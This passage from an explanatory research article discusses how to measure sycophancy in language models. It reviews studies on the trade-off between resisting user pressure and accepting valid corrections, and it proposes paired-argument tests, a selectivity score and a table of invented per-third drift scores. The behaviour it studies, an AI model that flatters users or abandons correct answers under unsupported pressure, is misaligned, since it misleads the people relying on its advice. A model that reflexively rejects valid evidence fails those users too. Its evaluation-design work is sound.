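Models trained to resist sycophancy can also reject correct suggestions. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), the user suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, while admitting to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4–46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning on the reasoning, accepted 64.8–79.6%.

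However, the user in this test gave no reasons. A model that can't work out the answer can't tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one, so rejecting both may be sensible. The test is informative only alongside one in which the same tentative user is wrong.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* separates pressure from evidence by measuring how often a model gives in to unsupported pressure and how often it changes its answer after receiving real evidence. The two behaviours depend on overlapping neurons and attention heads, and their steering directions also partly overlap. Trying to improve both resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence often still led to a trade-off. Removing the overlap between the two directions before steering produced modest gains in selectivity, which varied between models.

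*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares a user's claim with the same claim from a source that the prompt describes as reliable. Its results suggest that models defer to users partly because of a general tendency to update on new information. An intervention that weakens this tendency could therefore lower sycophancy scores but also make the model worse at using a reference book.

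Some evidence suggests that the trade-off depends on how much the model can write. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model has no room to finish reasoning, giving in and correcting itself behave like a single tendency, and suppressing one suppresses the other. With enough room, they become separate tendencies, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Benchmarks that demand a one-letter reply may therefore exaggerate the trade-off.

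The paper recommends reporting correction rates next to the rates of giving in and checking whether pushback does more harm than good overall. The arithmetic for such a check is simple. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of right answers that the model abandons, and r the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Pushback then changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × r − a × c

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly before pushback (a), then abandons 10% of its correct answers (c) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (r). Its accuracy falls by 2 points. If training cuts c to 5% and r to 10%, the sycophancy benchmark would show a big improvement, but accuracy would still fall by 2 points after pushback.

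A good test pairs valid pushback with invalid pushback that looks much the same. The similarity matters because detailed reasoning sways models even when its conclusion is wrong, and casual feedback sways them more than formal criticism, as Yao and colleagues note in discussing earlier work by Kim and Khashabi. If the valid arguments are long and the invalid ones short, a model could pass just by giving in to long arguments.

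For the hot-sauce business, the valid version could be: "I ran new adverts last month, and 400 customers signed up at $30 each." The invalid version could be: "I asked a friend last month, and he says costs always drop after 400 customers." Both are casual, specific and about advertising costs, but only the first changes the calculation. A simple measure of selectivity is

selectivity = P(changes its advice | valid) − P(changes its advice | invalid)

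The score is the difference between how often a model accepts good arguments and how often it accepts bad ones, so a model that always gives in and one that never changes its position both score zero. Evaluations should still report the two rates separately. If a model goes from accepting 90% of good arguments and 60% of bad ones to accepting 50% and 10%, its score rises from 30 points to 40, but it now rejects half of the good arguments.

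Researchers can also use the same pairing within a single answer. They could insert either a sound new consideration or an empty one as the second sentence, then check whether the rest of the answer changes position. This would distinguish drift from a justified change of position, such as when a model rechecks its arithmetic and finds its opening was wrong.

### Reporting early, middle and late scores

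Even a balanced test can miss drift if it gives each answer a single score. A better report would divide each answer into thirds and give the extra agreement in each third. Extra agreement is the agreement score when the user states an unsupported opinion minus the score with the control prompt. The report would also show how much the score for the last third changes when the user provides valid evidence. The figures below are invented and use the 0-to-6 agreement scale.

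| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Average | Late, with valid evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Training that fixes mainly the opening | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Training that works evenly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Training that stops all movement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The second and third models have the same average, but the second gives the user much more unwarranted encouragement when it makes its recommendation. The fourth looks best in every column except the last, where it barely responds to the news that advertising now costs $30 per customer.
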